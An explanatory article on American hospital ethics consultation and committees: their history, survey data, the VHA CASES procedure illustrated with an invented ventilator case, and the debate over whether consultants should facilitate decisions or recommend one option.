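# Hospital ethics consultation and ethics committees as models for moral advice from AI

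## What hospital ethics committees and consultants are, and how they spread

Clinical ethics consultation is a service that helps patients, families and hospital staff resolve moral uncertainty or conflict about a particular patient's care. The children of a man on a ventilator may disagree about whether he would want to stay on it, or a nurse may believe that a treatment is only drawing out a death. American hospitals began to set up such services in the 1970s, and most now have one. The people who staff them give moral advice to strangers as part of their job, usually on the record, about decisions that someone will act on within days. Their experience bears on the newer practice of asking AI systems for moral advice.

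### Consultants, committees and their neighbors

The main practice standard in the United States comes from the American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), which also sponsors a certification for consultants. The review draft of ASBH's *Core Competencies for Healthcare Ethics Consultants, 3rd ed*, since published, describes a case consultation as a response to a question about values that arises in a specific patient's ongoing care. The person who asks, called the requester, may be a patient, a relative, a physician, a nurse or an administrator. ASBH illustrates the limits of this definition with two questions about pacemakers. If a physician asks whether it would be right to switch off a particular patient's pacemaker, the consultant normally talks to the patient or whoever speaks for the patient, talks to the staff, and writes the outcome in the medical record. If the physician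 asks whether switching off pacemakers is acceptable in general, answering requires a literature review and perhaps a new hospital policy, and need not involve a patient.

Conflict is the most common reason for requesting an ethics consultation. *Klinische Ethikberatung* (Masel, Faihs and colleagues, 2025), a German-language account of a new service in Vienna, cites American data in which 34.6% of requests were for help resolving a conflict. Another 13.1% were for help with a clinical decision or treatment plan, 10% with communication between the parties, and 8.9% with an emotionally distressing situation.

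An ethics consultant carries out these consultations, alone or in a small team. An ethics committee is a standing body of people from several professions, often with a lay member or two. Its three tasks, according to Celie and Prager (2016) in *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States*, are to serve as a resource for difficult cases, to teach ethics to the staff and to its own members, and to write or review hospital policy. In many hospitals, the consultants are the committee members who respond to consultation requests. ASBH no longer supports bringing ordinary cases before the full committee. It reserves the full committee for two situations in which someone may have to make a ruling: when a patient cannot decide and has nobody to speak for them, and when someone demands treatment that the clinicians consider inappropriate.

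A research ethics board, known in the United States as an institutional review board, differs from a hospital ethics committee in that it approves or rejects studies on human subjects. Congress provided for such boards in 1974, after a journalist exposed the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service had left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Federal rules now require any institution that does federally funded research on people to have one, but no federal law has ever required a hospital to have an ethics committee. Celie and Prager add that proper consent procedures go a long way toward satisfying a research board, whereas an ethics committee that finds the consent form in order must still ask whether the staff have respected the patient.

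Ethics consultants do not give legal advice either, although they can easily slip into it. Families often want to know who may decide for an unconscious relative, which depends on state law. A consultant may explain the state's order of priority among relatives, but ASBH tells consultants to refer requests for legal advice to the hospital's lawyers or risk managers. Chaplains offer spiritual support and may help a family that is unsure what its religion requires. Many consultants are also chaplains, nurses or physicians, and ASBH expects anyone who holds two roles to make clear which one they are performing. Consultants also refuse to investigate complaints of misconduct, since staff who saw them as "the ethics police" would stop asking for their help.

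Palliative care teams do the work most similar to that of ethics consultants. They also talk with patients and families about values and try to settle disputes, but almost always for patients near the end of life, and they treat pain and other symptoms. Ethics consultants take questions from all areas of medicine and don't treat patients.

### Who decides, and by what principles

Many consultations concern who has the right to make a decision. Decision-making capacity is a patient's ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice about treatment. It is specific to a particular decision at a particular time, so a confused patient may be able to say which daughter should speak for her but be unable to weigh the risks of an operation. A well-informed patient with capacity may refuse any treatment, including one that keeps her alive, even if her family and physicians object. However, ASBH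 notes that patients cannot insist on an intervention that is not medically appropriate.

When a patient lacks capacity, a surrogate decides. The surrogate may be an agent the patient named in advance, a court-appointed guardian, or the relative whom state law ranks highest. Surrogates should choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard known as substituted judgment. If nobody knows what that would have been, they should choose what best serves the patient's interests.

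Consultants usually describe the moral side of a case with four principles. Autonomy means that clinicians should respect the choices of people who are able to make them, and give them the information they need to choose. Beneficence means acting for the patient's good. Nonmaleficence means not causing harm unless the expected benefit justifies it. Justice means distributing scarce treatment and burdens fairly, and treating similar patients alike.

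Three of these ideas appear in the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement on research ethics by a US national commission: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. The philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out all four for medicine as a whole in the same year. In *Who am I to Say?*, the physicians Frush and Curlin (2026), drawing on the sociologist John Evans, argue that the list succeeded because it gave the new profession of bioethics a method that seemed open to people of any belief. Theologians had been prominent in the early debates on medical ethics, but a public that disagreed about religion and morals was unlikely to accept rulings based on one adviser's convictions.

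These principles come with no ranking, however. Suppose that a man with a gangrenous foot understands that he will probably die without an amputation, and refuses it. Beneficence is a reason to operate, and autonomy is a reason to leave him alone. Most American consultants would put autonomy first, because law and professional custom allow a patient with capacity to refuse. Where law and custom don't settle the question, someone has to weigh one principle against another, and Frush and Curlin complain that the field has no shared moral framework for doing so. The disagreement over what an adviser should do begins with such cases.

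### From a dialysis committee to an accreditation rule

Histories of ethics committees usually start in Seattle. In 1960 the physician Belding Scribner developed a tube that could stay in a patient's arm, so the same person could be connected to a dialysis machine repeatedly. Kidney failure was no longer always fatal, but the center that opened in Seattle soon afterward could treat only a few of the people who needed dialysis. Physicians screened the candidates on medical grounds, and a committee of seven, most of them laypeople, then chose among those who remained. The members worked anonymously and had no fixed criteria. They considered factors such as income, dependents and churchgoing. In 1962 *Life* magazine reported on the committee under the headline "They decide who lives, who dies", as quoted by Masel and colleagues.

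The Seattle committee established that people outside medicine could share in a life-and-death decision. It also showed that a committee without stated criteria can fall back on its members' ideas of a worthy life. But it distributed places rather than giving advice, and the kind of committee that later became common in hospitals was shaped more by a court.

Karen Ann Quinlan, a 21-year-old woman in New Jersey, stopped breathing in April 1975 and never regained consciousness. Her father asked her physicians to remove the ventilator, and they refused. In March 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled for the father. If the family and the physicians agreed that she had no reasonable chance of returning to a conscious state, they were to consult the hospital's "ethics committee" or a similar body. If that body concurred, the physicians could withdraw the ventilator without anyone facing civil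 or criminal liability. The judges had taken the idea from an article by a pediatrician, Karen Teel, and few hospitals had such a committee at the time. The ruling gave ethics committees a place in law as an alternative to going to court each time, although the judges wanted the committee to confirm a medical prognosis.

The federal government became involved through the disputes over "Baby Doe." In April 1982 a baby was born in Bloomington, Indiana, with Down syndrome and a blocked esophagus. The parents declined the surgery that would have let the baby feed, the state courts let their decision stand, and the baby died within a week. The Reagan administration responded with rules that required hospitals to post a hotline number anyone could use to report the neglect of a disabled infant to federal officials. Pediatricians objected to investigators on the ward and proposed that hospitals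 set up review committees instead. The administration's revised rule of 1984 encouraged such committees. The Supreme Court struck down the rule's mandatory parts in 1986, but by then hospitals had a practical reason to form committees, which they preferred to outside inspectors.

Meanwhile, a presidential commission on medical ethics had given the idea a more general justification. In its 1983 report, *Deciding to Forego Life-Sustaining Treatment*, the commission held that patients or their surrogates should normally make such decisions together with clinicians, and that courts should be a last resort. It recommended that hospitals develop their own ways to review and consult on these decisions, especially for patients who could not decide for themselves, and it named ethics committees as one option. According to Celie and Prager, only about 1% of American hospitals had an ethics committee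 that year.

In 1992 the Joint Commission, a private body that inspects and accredits hospitals, began requiring every accredited hospital to have a mechanism for addressing ethical issues in patient care. Its accreditation is one route to payment from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people. The Commission did not say what counted as a mechanism, so a hospital could comply with a trained service or with a committee that hardly ever met. Experts told American Medical News (2008) that too many committees were bare-bones efforts to satisfy the requirement. The newspaper reported that only 18% of consultants received extra pay for the work.

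The requirement probably helped the movement spread more than it helped start it. According to the Greenwall Foundation's *After 20 years concerns about hospital ethics consult services remain*, consultation was already an established practice by the late 1980s. In February 2023 the Joint Commission retired the requirement for a process to address ethical issues, as *The Joint Commission’s Updated Ethics Standards Spark Debate* (2023) recounts. Bioethicists protested, and the Hastings Center's *Where is Clinical Ethics in the Revised Hospital Accreditation Standards?* pointed out that nothing else in the standards had governed clinical ethics services. The Joint Commission restored the requirement that August, and its notice, *Requirement for addressing ethical issues*, presented the change as reinforcing a longstanding expectation.

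The Joint Commission (2025) changed the wording again in its hospital requirements for 2026. The standard that used to contain the ethics process is still titled "Ethical principles guide the hospital's business practices," but its numbered elements now start at two, and the two that remain concern telling certain long-stay residents what they will have to pay. Even if the expectation survives elsewhere in the rewritten manual, hospitals keep these services going with little outside compulsion.

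### The spread in numbers

Most of what is known about American practice comes from two national surveys led by the physician Ellen Fox. For each, her team drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, with larger hospitals over-represented, and surveyed the person most involved in ethics consultation at each hospital. The first survey was carried out in 1999–2000 and published in 2007, and the second ran from March 2017 to September 2018. *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals* (Fox, Danis and colleagues, 2021) compares the results.

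| | 1999–2000 | 2017–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86.3% |
| Hospitals whose service handled at least one case in the past year | 63% | 74% |
| Case consultations per year, national estimate | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Median case consultations per service per year | 3 | 3 |
| People carrying out consultations, national estimate | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Consultants with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
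| Consultants who learned without formal supervision | 45% | 41.3% |
| Cases ending in a single recommended course of action | 46% | 46.3% |
| Cases ending in a range of acceptable options | 41% | 49.6% |
| Cases ending in no specific recommendation | 13% | 4.1% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19.1% |

The 1% figure from 1983 and the 81% figure from the first survey are less than two decades apart. Services were most common in large hospitals. In 1999–2000 every hospital with more than 400 beds had one, though some later accounts, including that of Masel and colleagues, mistakenly put the threshold at 100 beds. In the second survey, about 98% of hospitals with more than 400 beds had a service, compared with 76% of those with fewer than 100. Services have spread in Europe too. Masel and colleagues report that 87% of Austrian hospitals say they offer consultations,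 though staff there use them less often than Americans do.

Many hospitals that have an ethics consultation service rarely use it. The total number of consultations nearly doubled between the surveys, but the median stayed at three a year because almost all of the growth was in hospitals with at least 400 beds. Hospitals with 500 beds or more averaged 74.5 consultations a year. Hospitals with fewer than 100 beds make up half of all American general hospitals. Those that had a service averaged 1.7 consultations a year, and more than a quarter of these services had handled no cases in the past year. Masel and colleagues estimate that the national total equals about 0.16% of hospital admissions.

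Ethics consultations are mostly done by clinicians who have another job. In the second survey, physicians made up 24% of those who had carried out consultations in the past year and nurses 23%, followed by social workers (11%), chaplains (10%) and administrators (9%). Lawyers made up 3.4%, philosophers 2.8%, and people described by respondents as ethicists or bioethicists 2%. The share with graduate training rose from 5% to 8%, but the increase was not statistically significant. About 40% had learned under the formal supervision of an experienced colleague, and about as many had taught themselves. The median active service had seven people, so a consultant in a small hospital with two or three cases a year may get very little practice.

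Among hospitals with an active service, 65% had a small team handle most consultations, 19% used a single consultant (twice the earlier share), and 16% still used the full committee. ASBH has now given up using the full committee for ordinary cases.

Services recommended a single best course of action in 46% of cases in both surveys, although the profession spent much of the time between the surveys writing standards that urge restraint. ASBH warns consultants to be careful about recommending one course when several seem ethically acceptable. Consultants may still be following this advice, since in some cases only one of the proposed courses is defensible, and ASBH then expects them to explain why the others are not. In the second survey, 14.6% of services never recommended a single course and 7.7% always did. Differences between their patients can hardly explain that spread, so consultants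 evidently disagree about whether their task is to give an answer.

All of these numbers come from one informant at each hospital, who presumably answered largely from memory. Response rates were high (87% in the first survey and 77% in the second), and the hospitals that took part resembled the full sample in size, ownership and teaching status. The counts of services and staff are probably accurate. The breakdown of cases by type of recommendation is less reliable, because respondents may have classified the same advice differently, some as a "range of acceptable actions" and others as a recommendation with alternatives.

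### Four views of the adviser's role

Consultants disagree about their task in both theory and practice. *Clinical ethics consultations* (Bell, Salis and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on the services, found models that treat the ethicist as a facilitator, as an expert to consult or as someone with authority to decide. Four positions on what the consultant's task is have organized defenders.

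In ethics facilitation, the standard American approach, the consultant identifies the ethically acceptable options and helps the person entitled to decide choose among them. Supporters of directive counsel, including Frush and Curlin, want the adviser to say which option is morally best and leave the patient free to refuse it. In moral case deliberation, which has the most support in Europe, staff reason together about one of their own cases with a facilitator who gives no verdict. Advocates of adjudication think some disputes will end only when a committee or similar body makes a decision with binding or legal effect.

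## How a consultation is carried out, step by step

American standards describe a fairly uniform procedure for a consultation, built around ethics facilitation. An invented case illustrates it. Mrs. Hale, who is 78, has been on a ventilator since a severe stroke twelve days ago. She can't communicate, and she left no written wishes. Her daughter wants treatment to continue, but her son says their mother would have refused it. Her doctors expect little recovery and need a decision soon, because a patient who stays on a ventilator for weeks usually needs an operation to replace the tube in her mouth with one in her windpipe.

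The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs the US Department of Veterans Affairs' national hospital system for former members of the armed forces, divides a consultation into five steps under the acronym CASES (VHA, 2009). The consultant clarifies the request, assembles the relevant information, synthesizes it, explains the synthesis to the people involved, and supports the process by following up afterward. *Ethics Consultation*, a primer for the department's staff by Fox, Berkowitz and colleagues, compares the steps to the standard format physicians use to take a history and examine a patient. Kenneth Berkowitz told the trade publisher Relias Media that the structure was meant partly to keep consultations consistent across the system (*VHA Uses Comprehensive Approach to Ethics Evaluation*). Another reason for the structure is that nobody can judge moral advice by its outcome alone,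 so ASBH gives much weight to how the consultant arrived at it.

### Taking the request

In the invented case, a night nurse calls the ethics service after the brother and sister argue at the bedside. The attending physician, who is responsible for Mrs. Hale's care, thinks the family just needs more time and would rather keep outsiders away, but can't stop the consultation. Under the 2024 review draft of ASBH's standards, anyone involved in a case may request one, and nobody in authority may veto it. VA's leaflet *Not sure what to do?* (2023) tells patients at its hospitals that anyone can ask for a consultation and that the service is free. A veto would cut people off from the service the hospital set up for concerns like theirs, and it would hurt those with the least power most. However, someone with no involvement in the case, such as a visitor who overhears a conversation about a stranger,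 can't request a consultation.

The attending physician has to be told about the request. This is partly a courtesy, but the physician may also know of a medical reason to delay an interview, such as a patient's severe paranoia. Physicians may decline to take part, like anyone else, but according to ASBH, a refusal is often a sign that trust has broken down.

A consultant calls the nurse back within one business day if the matter is routine and on the same day if it is urgent. The consultant asks the nurse about her role in the case, what the staff have already tried and what kind of help she wants. The consultant also corrects any false expectations, such as that consultants will take over the decision or automatically endorse the requester's position.

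Before going further, the consultant checks that the nurse wants help with an ethical concern and that it involves a current patient. Fox and colleagues advise giving requesters the benefit of the doubt about whether a concern is ethical, but the consultant would still refer some questions, such as whether the daughter could sue, to the hospital's lawyers, and others, such as whether Mrs. Hale might wake up, to a neurologist. ASBH gives three reasons for referring such questions: consultants may lack the expertise, their time is scarce, and staff trust them more when their role is clear. If a question has both legal and ethical parts, the consultant refers only the legal part.

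If the nurse had called to report that a colleague was falsifying records, the consultant would have sent her to the compliance office. Although consultants aren't "the ethics police", they can't promise to keep everything they learn confidential. ASBH expects consultants to tell the parties that a consultant may have to report an egregious violation, such as a refusal to disclose a serious medical error.

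Hospitals disagree about anonymous requests. A nurse who fears retaliation has good reason to withhold her name, but then the consultant has no one to reply to. ASBH also notes that anonymous requests typically amount to accusations. It recommends that anyone be able to talk to a consultant in confidence, as long as they understand that confidentiality limits what the consultant can do.

If the nurse had instead stopped the consultant in a corridor and asked whether a daughter can keep her mother on a ventilator, she would have been requesting a curbside consultation. Consultants should generally decline these requests when they concern a live case, because the requester may have some of the facts wrong or leave out somebody's point of view. This nurse has met the daughter many times and the son once, and she assumes that the daughter is the surrogate. A quick answer based on her account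 would probably be that the daughter decides, which would be wrong because the two children have equal standing. A consultant who feels obliged to answer may speak in general terms, but shouldn't recommend anything for a particular patient without a full consultation.

The consultant then tells the daughter and son about the consultation, explains the reason for it and invites them to take part. Otherwise, strangers could give advice about their mother's death without their knowledge. Fox and colleagues say formal consent is unnecessary because a consultation isn't a treatment. The standards are less definite when a patient or surrogate objects to the consultation itself. Fox and colleagues want the consultant to seriously consider whether to continue, and ASBH calls the question controversial.

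ASBH also allows rare exceptions to notification. In its example, a team wants to know whether it has to tell the patient about a treatment option, and notifying her of the consultation would reveal that option. The exception makes sense, but the patient then has no say in a discussion about what to hide from her. ASBH therefore wants someone to review every consultation that excluded the patient or surrogate.

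### Framing the question

Fox and colleagues think wording the ethics question can be the hardest and most important part of a consultation. They offer two formulas, both starting with the uncertainty or conflict about values. The open version continues with "what decisions or actions are ethically justifiable?" In the closed version, the consultant names one action and asks whether it is ethically justifiable.

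For Mrs. Hale, the open version of the question might be, "Given that the daughter thinks continued treatment is best for her mother, and the son believes their mother would have refused it, what decisions about the ventilator are ethically justifiable?" The closed version would be, "Is it justifiable to withdraw the ventilator?" The closed version is easier to answer, but it puts the daughter on the defensive and leaves out any options between stopping treatment now and continuing it indefinitely.

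Fox and colleagues discuss a similar ventilator case in the primer and advise against describing the conflict as autonomy versus beneficence, because such abstract terms may not help the people involved. The terms would also be premature in Mrs. Hale's case, since nobody has yet established what she would have chosen.

The first wording of the question is based on very little information, so VHA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary Template* (2008) requires the consultant to re-examine the question after gathering the facts and rewrite it if necessary.

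### Reading the record and talking to people

CASES divides the information into four kinds: medical facts, the patient's preferences and interests, those of other parties, and ethics knowledge, which includes hospital policies, professional codes and published literature. The consultant starts with Mrs. Hale's medical record, because the nurse's summary is only one person's view. The record may also reveal how the staff feel, such as sadness about a dying patient, which can help explain why a team is reluctant to limit treatment.

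The consultant then visits Mrs. Hale, even though she doesn't respond. A visit can reveal distress that nobody has written down, and some patients who can't make decisions can still show that they are in pain or dislike a feeding tube. On VHA's *Ethics Case Consultation Summary* form (2007), consultants who didn't read the record or see the patient must explain why.

The consultant talks to the staff next. The attending physician has written that Mrs. Hale has no prospect of "meaningful recovery", which mixes a prediction with an opinion about what makes life worthwhile. Fox and colleagues give a similar example, in which a kidney specialist calls dialysis futile. She might mean that it won't work, or that it would work but isn't worth doing for a patient with severe cognitive impairment. To find out what a physician means, the consultant asks for specifics, such as the patient's chances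 of surviving a month or leaving intensive care, and whether those estimates come from data or general impressions. Mrs. Hale's physician explains that she could live for months on the ventilator and has perhaps 1 chance in 20 of understanding speech again. A number like this is more useful to the family than "unlikely", which people interpret in very different ways.

The consultant interviews the children separately. The son remembers that after visiting an aunt in a nursing home, their mother said she never wanted to live like that. The daughter remembers the remark too, but thinks their mother was upset because the aunt had no visitors. The consultant heard the son's version first and may give it too much weight. To counter this bias, Fox and colleagues recommend deliberately considering the opposite of one's first impression and checking important claims with a second source. The consultant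 also calls Mrs. Hale's family doctor, who never discussed the subject with her.

### Holding a meeting

Fox and colleagues advise against calling a formal meeting in every case to collect the facts, as some consultants do. Meetings take a long time to arrange, a group of hospital staff can intimidate a family, and a consultant who arrives unprepared has little chance to check what people say. A meeting is more useful after the interviews, if the parties don't understand each other or doubt that anyone has represented their views fairly, and both are true of Mrs. Hale's children.

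The consultant, a nurse by training, opens the meeting by explaining that she is there as an ethics consultant and won't give clinical advice. If she had been one of Mrs. Hale's nurses, ASBH would have expected her to bring in another consultant. She sets ground rules, such as letting people finish, and asks the physician to describe the prognosis in plain language. She also makes sure the children speak early and at length, because the staff know far more about medicine and are in a familiar setting.

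Then she asks both children what their mother would say if she could join the conversation. Fox and colleagues suggest this kind of question as a way to apply substituted judgment. The daughter had been explaining why she couldn't bear to lose her mother. Now she says she doesn't know what her mother would choose, but that her mother was a fighter.

### Analyzing the case

Consultants who use CASES follow set steps, but they choose how to reason about what they have found. Fox and colleagues recommend combining several approaches, and warn that inexperienced consultants tend to apply the four principles of medical ethics too simply. One alternative is the four-box method, which the philosopher Albert Jonsen, the physician Mark Siegler and the lawyer William Winslade published in 1982. *Managing Ethical Dilemmas in End-Stage Neurodegenerative Diseases*, a clinical review, reports that many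 hospital ethics committees use it.

The method sorts the facts of a case under four topics. The table lists some of the questions from the chart in the University of Washington's *Bioethics Tools*, with answers for the invented case.

| Topic | Some of the questions | Mrs. Hale |
|---|---|---|
| Medical indications | What is the problem? What are the goals of treatment, and how likely is it to achieve them? | A severe stroke. The ventilator can keep her alive for months, with perhaps 1 chance in 20 that she will understand speech again. |
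| Patient preferences | Can she decide? If not, did she express any wishes earlier, and who is the surrogate? | She can't decide. Her children interpret her one known remark differently, and they have equal standing. |
| Quality of life | What deficits would remain if treatment succeeded? Could bias affect the staff's view of such a life? | She would probably need nursing care permanently. The physician considers this a poor outcome. |
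| Contextual features | Do relatives have interests of their own? Do money, religion, law or scarce resources matter? | The daughter lives in her mother's house. The intensive care unit is short of beds. |

Jonsen, Siegler and Winslade (1998), in *Introduction to Clinical Ethics, 4th edition*, start with facts because, they explain, a principle has little definite meaning until the circumstances are known. Their example is Dax Cowart, a 25-year-old Texan who suffered burns over 65% of his body in a gas explosion in 1973 and repeatedly asked his doctors to let him die. How much weight autonomy gave his refusal depended on facts from several topics. In the first weeks, his doctors assumed that he lacked the capacity to refuse, and they relied on his mother's consent. A psychiatric consultation later confirmed his capacity, and by then his chance of survival had risen from about 20% to almost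 100%. Consultants always take the topics in the same order so that they don't skip any, but the order doesn't rank them.

After filling in the boxes, the consultant looks for a paradigm case, a similar case with clear facts and a widely accepted resolution. For Mrs. Hale, the nearest might be the case of a patient who had clearly refused long-term ventilation in advance, where doctors should withdraw it. Her case differs because the only evidence of her wishes is an ambiguous remark about somebody else.

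*The "four quadrants" approach to clinical ethics case analysis* (Sokol, 2008) applies the method to a similar problem. A 59-year-old man refused brain surgery when his doctors thought he had a malignant tumor, with a 10–60% chance of surviving five years if treated. He then fell into a coma, and a new scan suggested a benign tumor, with a 60% chance of living at least ten years after surgery. Sokol concluded that the refusal probably didn't extend to the new situation and that the surgeon could operate. Mrs. Hale's consultant likewise has to ask whether a remark about an aunt's nursing home covers a ventilator after a stroke.

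Sokol used the boxes to find the right question, but his answer depended on how he read the patient's motives. The patient had watched his sister-in-law suffer after brain surgery and dreaded the same fate. An analyst who gave this fear more weight could have filled in the same boxes and told the surgeon not to operate. Sokol accepts that the method can't resolve a dilemma by itself, and describes the fourth box as a hotchpotch. Jonsen and colleagues call quality of life a perilous topic because it invites prejudice.

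PALTmed's *creating ethics deliberating process*, guidance from an association for long-term care medicine, presents CASES and the four boxes as potentially complementary. They fit together well because CASES organizes the consultant's work and the boxes organize the facts, but they can also conflict. A consultant who reads the fourth box carefully will notice that the daughter could lose her home if her mother dies. Yet Fox and colleagues warn against speculating about a surrogate's conflicts of interest, partly because most patients want their surrogate to decide anyway. A reasonable compromise is to note the fact and challenge the daughter only if her choices clearly contradict what her mother wanted.

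### Making a recommendation

Fox and colleagues report that a surprising number of consultations end once everyone knows who has the right to decide. Who has that right depends on the kind of decision. In the fictional example on the VHA form, a son follows the advice of a long-dead psychic and wants his father, who has tuberculosis, to inhale apple brandy fumes through his breathing tube. The consultants conclude that the decision belongs to the attending physician, because the question is which treatments are medically acceptable. They still recommend that the team consider a harmless part of the request, rubbing olive oil on the father's chest. The consultants record that the son still disagrees.

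Mrs. Hale's doctors are still willing to offer the ventilator, so the choice belongs to her surrogate. The VHA form lists a patient's children together, after the spouse and before parents and siblings, and the law in the invented state is similar. Neither child can overrule the other. When it is unclear who should decide, ASBH wants the parties to have a fair procedure for settling disputes, with the courts as a last resort.

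The consultant considers four options. Withdrawing the ventilator and keeping Mrs. Hale comfortable is justifiable if her children agree that she would have wanted this. Continuing treatment is justifiable while her wishes remain uncertain. The physician cannot simply withdraw the ventilator over the children's objections, because doctors may not withhold life-sustaining treatment based on their own view that a patient's quality of life is poor. If the physician insists, the consultant takes the matter to the head of the department.

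The fourth option comes up at the meeting, where the consultant is looking for something neither side has proposed. The team would continue the ventilator for ten more days and watch for agreed signs of improvement, such as following a simple command. Both children accept this, and the consultant recommends it, along with a second meeting on a fixed date. The recommendation is mostly about process, which ASBH says is the most common kind. People with rival views of the consultant's role disagree about whether she should also have told the children which choice she thought morally best.

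### Writing it down and following up

The consultant explains the result to each participant and then writes a note in Mrs. Hale's medical record. The note covers the request, the ethics question, the facts and their sources, the analysis, the options and why each is or isn't justifiable, who should decide, whether the parties agreed, and the plan. Some clinicians will read only the recommendations and the plan, so VHA advises taking special care with those parts. The family may also read the note, so it should say that the children interpret their mother's remark differently and avoid describing the daughter as "difficult" or "in denial".

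The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH) says that advice affecting a patient's care belongs in the patient's record, and considers it substandard practice to leave it out. A written note lets the next shift see what the consultant advised and lets others hold her accountable for it. Some hospitals worry that these notes could be used against them in court. Observations about the consultation itself, such as who dominated the meeting, can go into the ethics service's internal files.

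After ten days Mrs. Hale has not improved, and her children still disagree. The consultant reopens the case and arranges the second meeting. If that fails, she will refer the family to the hospital's dispute procedure. By following up, consultants also learn whether anyone took their advice and, if not, whether it was impractical or somebody undermined it. VA services invite participants to fill out a feedback form, and Fox and colleagues want consultants to compare what they did in each case with the standards. Consultants should also look for patterns across cases. If several families a year are arguing over patients whom nobody ever asked about their wishes, the hospital should probably start asking patients earlier.

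It is hard to know how many consultations include all of these steps. Hospitals probably neglect the review most, since few formally evaluate their service, and a team that rarely gets a case has little chance to notice a pattern.

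## The case for facilitating a decision without making it

Mrs. Hale's consultant told the family which choices about the ventilator were acceptable and who could make them, but she never said which one she would make. Supporters of ethics facilitation think she was right not to tell them.

The argument for only facilitating starts from moral disagreement, since people who have thought hard about when to stop a ventilator still reach opposite conclusions. Gasparetto, Jox and Picozzi (2018) set out the reasoning in *The Notion of Neutrality in Clinical Ethics Consultation*, although they want consultants to do more than facilitate. If conflicting views are all well justified, nobody is in a privileged position to choose between them. A cardiologist can cite trials when recommending a drug, but an ethics consultant has no comparable evidence that four more months on a ventilator are better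 or worse than an earlier death, and a consultant who gives a verdict anyway may sideline the patient.

Law, hospital policy and professional codes already settle many questions people might disagree about, such as whether a patient with capacity may refuse treatment. A consultant can know these rules better than the family and staff without having better moral judgment. The consultant's task is therefore to explain the limits the rules set and to help the person entitled to decide choose within them. ASBH regards the best decision within those limits as the one that fits the patient's values and the clinicians' best medical judgment.

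### The two approaches ASBH rejected

The task force behind ASBH's 1998 standards placed ethics facilitation between two approaches it rejected, as *Are Ethics Committee Members Competent to Consult?* (2000) recounts. In the "authoritarian" approach, the consultant takes over as the main moral decision-maker. An authoritarian consultant might have heard both of Mrs. Hale's children, concluded that the son was right and told the physician to remove the ventilator. In "pure facilitation", the consultant aims only to get everyone to agree, regardless of what they agree on.

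Anita Tarzian, a nurse and ethics consultant who led the first revision of the standards, discussed both extremes in *Core competencies for ethics consultations* (2008). She traced the authoritarian style to the field's paternalistic early years, when some consultants assumed they knew the right answer and would enlighten everyone else. To illustrate the opposite problem, she described a patient whose living will refuses life support in certain circumstances. If those circumstances arise and the people at the bedside want to use a ventilator anyway, a pure facilitator could help them agree on it, but an ethics facilitator would have to tell them that the plan is unacceptable.

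Some services have come close to pure facilitation. Rubenfeld (1998), in *Ethics Consults*, commented on a study from an intensive care unit in Richmond, where two clinicians with ethics training tried to stimulate discussion among the staff but gave no legal information and did not meet the families. Rubenfeld thought "ethics consultation" was probably a misnomer for this. That is fair by ASBH's definition, because although the staff may have talked to each other more, nobody had the job of speaking up if a plan violated a patient's rights.

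### When a consultant may recommend something

Ethics facilitation does allow recommendations. The table gives the rules in ASBH's review draft. The examples in the first row are ASBH's, and the others are invented.

| Situation | What the consultant may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The process needs a next step | Recommend the step | Try to reach the patient's daughter, assess the patient's capacity, or meet again in a week |
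| Someone proposes an unethical course | Recommend against it | A son asks the staff to hide a diagnosis from a patient who has asked for it |
| Only one of the proposed courses is justifiable | Recommend it and explain why the others are not justifiable | A patient with capacity refuses an amputation, and the surgeon proposes to sedate him and operate |
| Several courses are acceptable | Give the reasons for each, and be careful about recommending one | Mrs. Hale's children disagree about her ventilator, and nobody knows what she wanted |

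Consultants may also answer factual questions. A physician who asks about a professional society's guidelines on sedating dying patients should get a direct answer. ASBH sees no conflict between answering such questions and facilitating, because the consultant is reporting a rule that others made.

The guidance in the fourth row has changed over time. According to Gasparetto and colleagues, the 1998 standards let consultants share a personal moral view when several options were acceptable, as long as they justified it and labeled it as their own. The 2011 edition treated recommending one acceptable option over another as unacceptably authoritarian. The latest draft uses milder wording, telling consultants to "be careful". The 2011 edition also used "recommendation" both for telling people what to do and for laying out feasible options. This ambiguity may help explain why American services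 so often report recommending a single course.

In *Is there a need for a clear advice?*, Schmitz, Groß and Pauli (2021) analyzed all 243 ethics consultations at the university hospital in Aachen, Germany, from 2008 to 2019. The consultants always began by facilitating the discussion, and made a recommendation only if a participant asked for one or if the parties had settled on something unethical. Of the 236 consultations with a recorded outcome, 55.5% ended in a recommendation, and in every case someone had asked for it.

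Physicians wanted recommendations most. Consultations requested by a physician ended in a recommendation 62% of the time, compared with 26% for those requested by anyone else. Schmitz and colleagues suggest that physicians treat the ethics service like any other specialist they call for an opinion. Recommendations were also more common when relatives did not take part (72% against 47%). Wards with regular ethics rounds, where staff discussed the ethical side of each patient's care, asked for recommendations less often than other wards (43% against 63%). Practice in discussing ethics may have made the staff more confident in their own judgment, although the wards also differed in their patients and specialties.

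These figures give facilitators some support, since many people were satisfied with help in reaching their own decision. But a consultant who never recommended anything would have disappointed more than half of the requesters in Aachen. Schmitz and colleagues warn that a client's wish for advice doesn't by itself justify giving it.

### Educating a patient and influencing her

ASBH tests its rules on the case of a terminally ill woman who has capacity and clearly says she wants life-sustaining treatment withdrawn. Her family is unwilling to "give up" and presses her to continue. She agrees to wait for a while, despite her own wishes.

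She has at least two acceptable options, stopping treatment now or waiting as she has agreed, and the decision is hers. The consultant may talk to the family about the importance of respecting her values and guide the discussion to strengthen her authority to decide. Law, community values and the bioethics literature all support that authority, so the consultant isn't promoting a private opinion. However, the consultant must not unduly influence which option she picks, even if the consultant thinks her family is bullying her.

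ASBH says there is a fine line between educating someone, which may involve some persuasion, and exerting undue influence. A consultant who tells a patient that she can stop treatment today and that her family can't overrule her is educating her, while one who tells her that she has suffered enough and should let go is exerting undue influence. A question like "Does your family know how tired you are?" is harder to classify. It might help her say something she has been holding back, but it also suggests an answer, and a sick person may find it hard to resist a suggestion from a hospital official.

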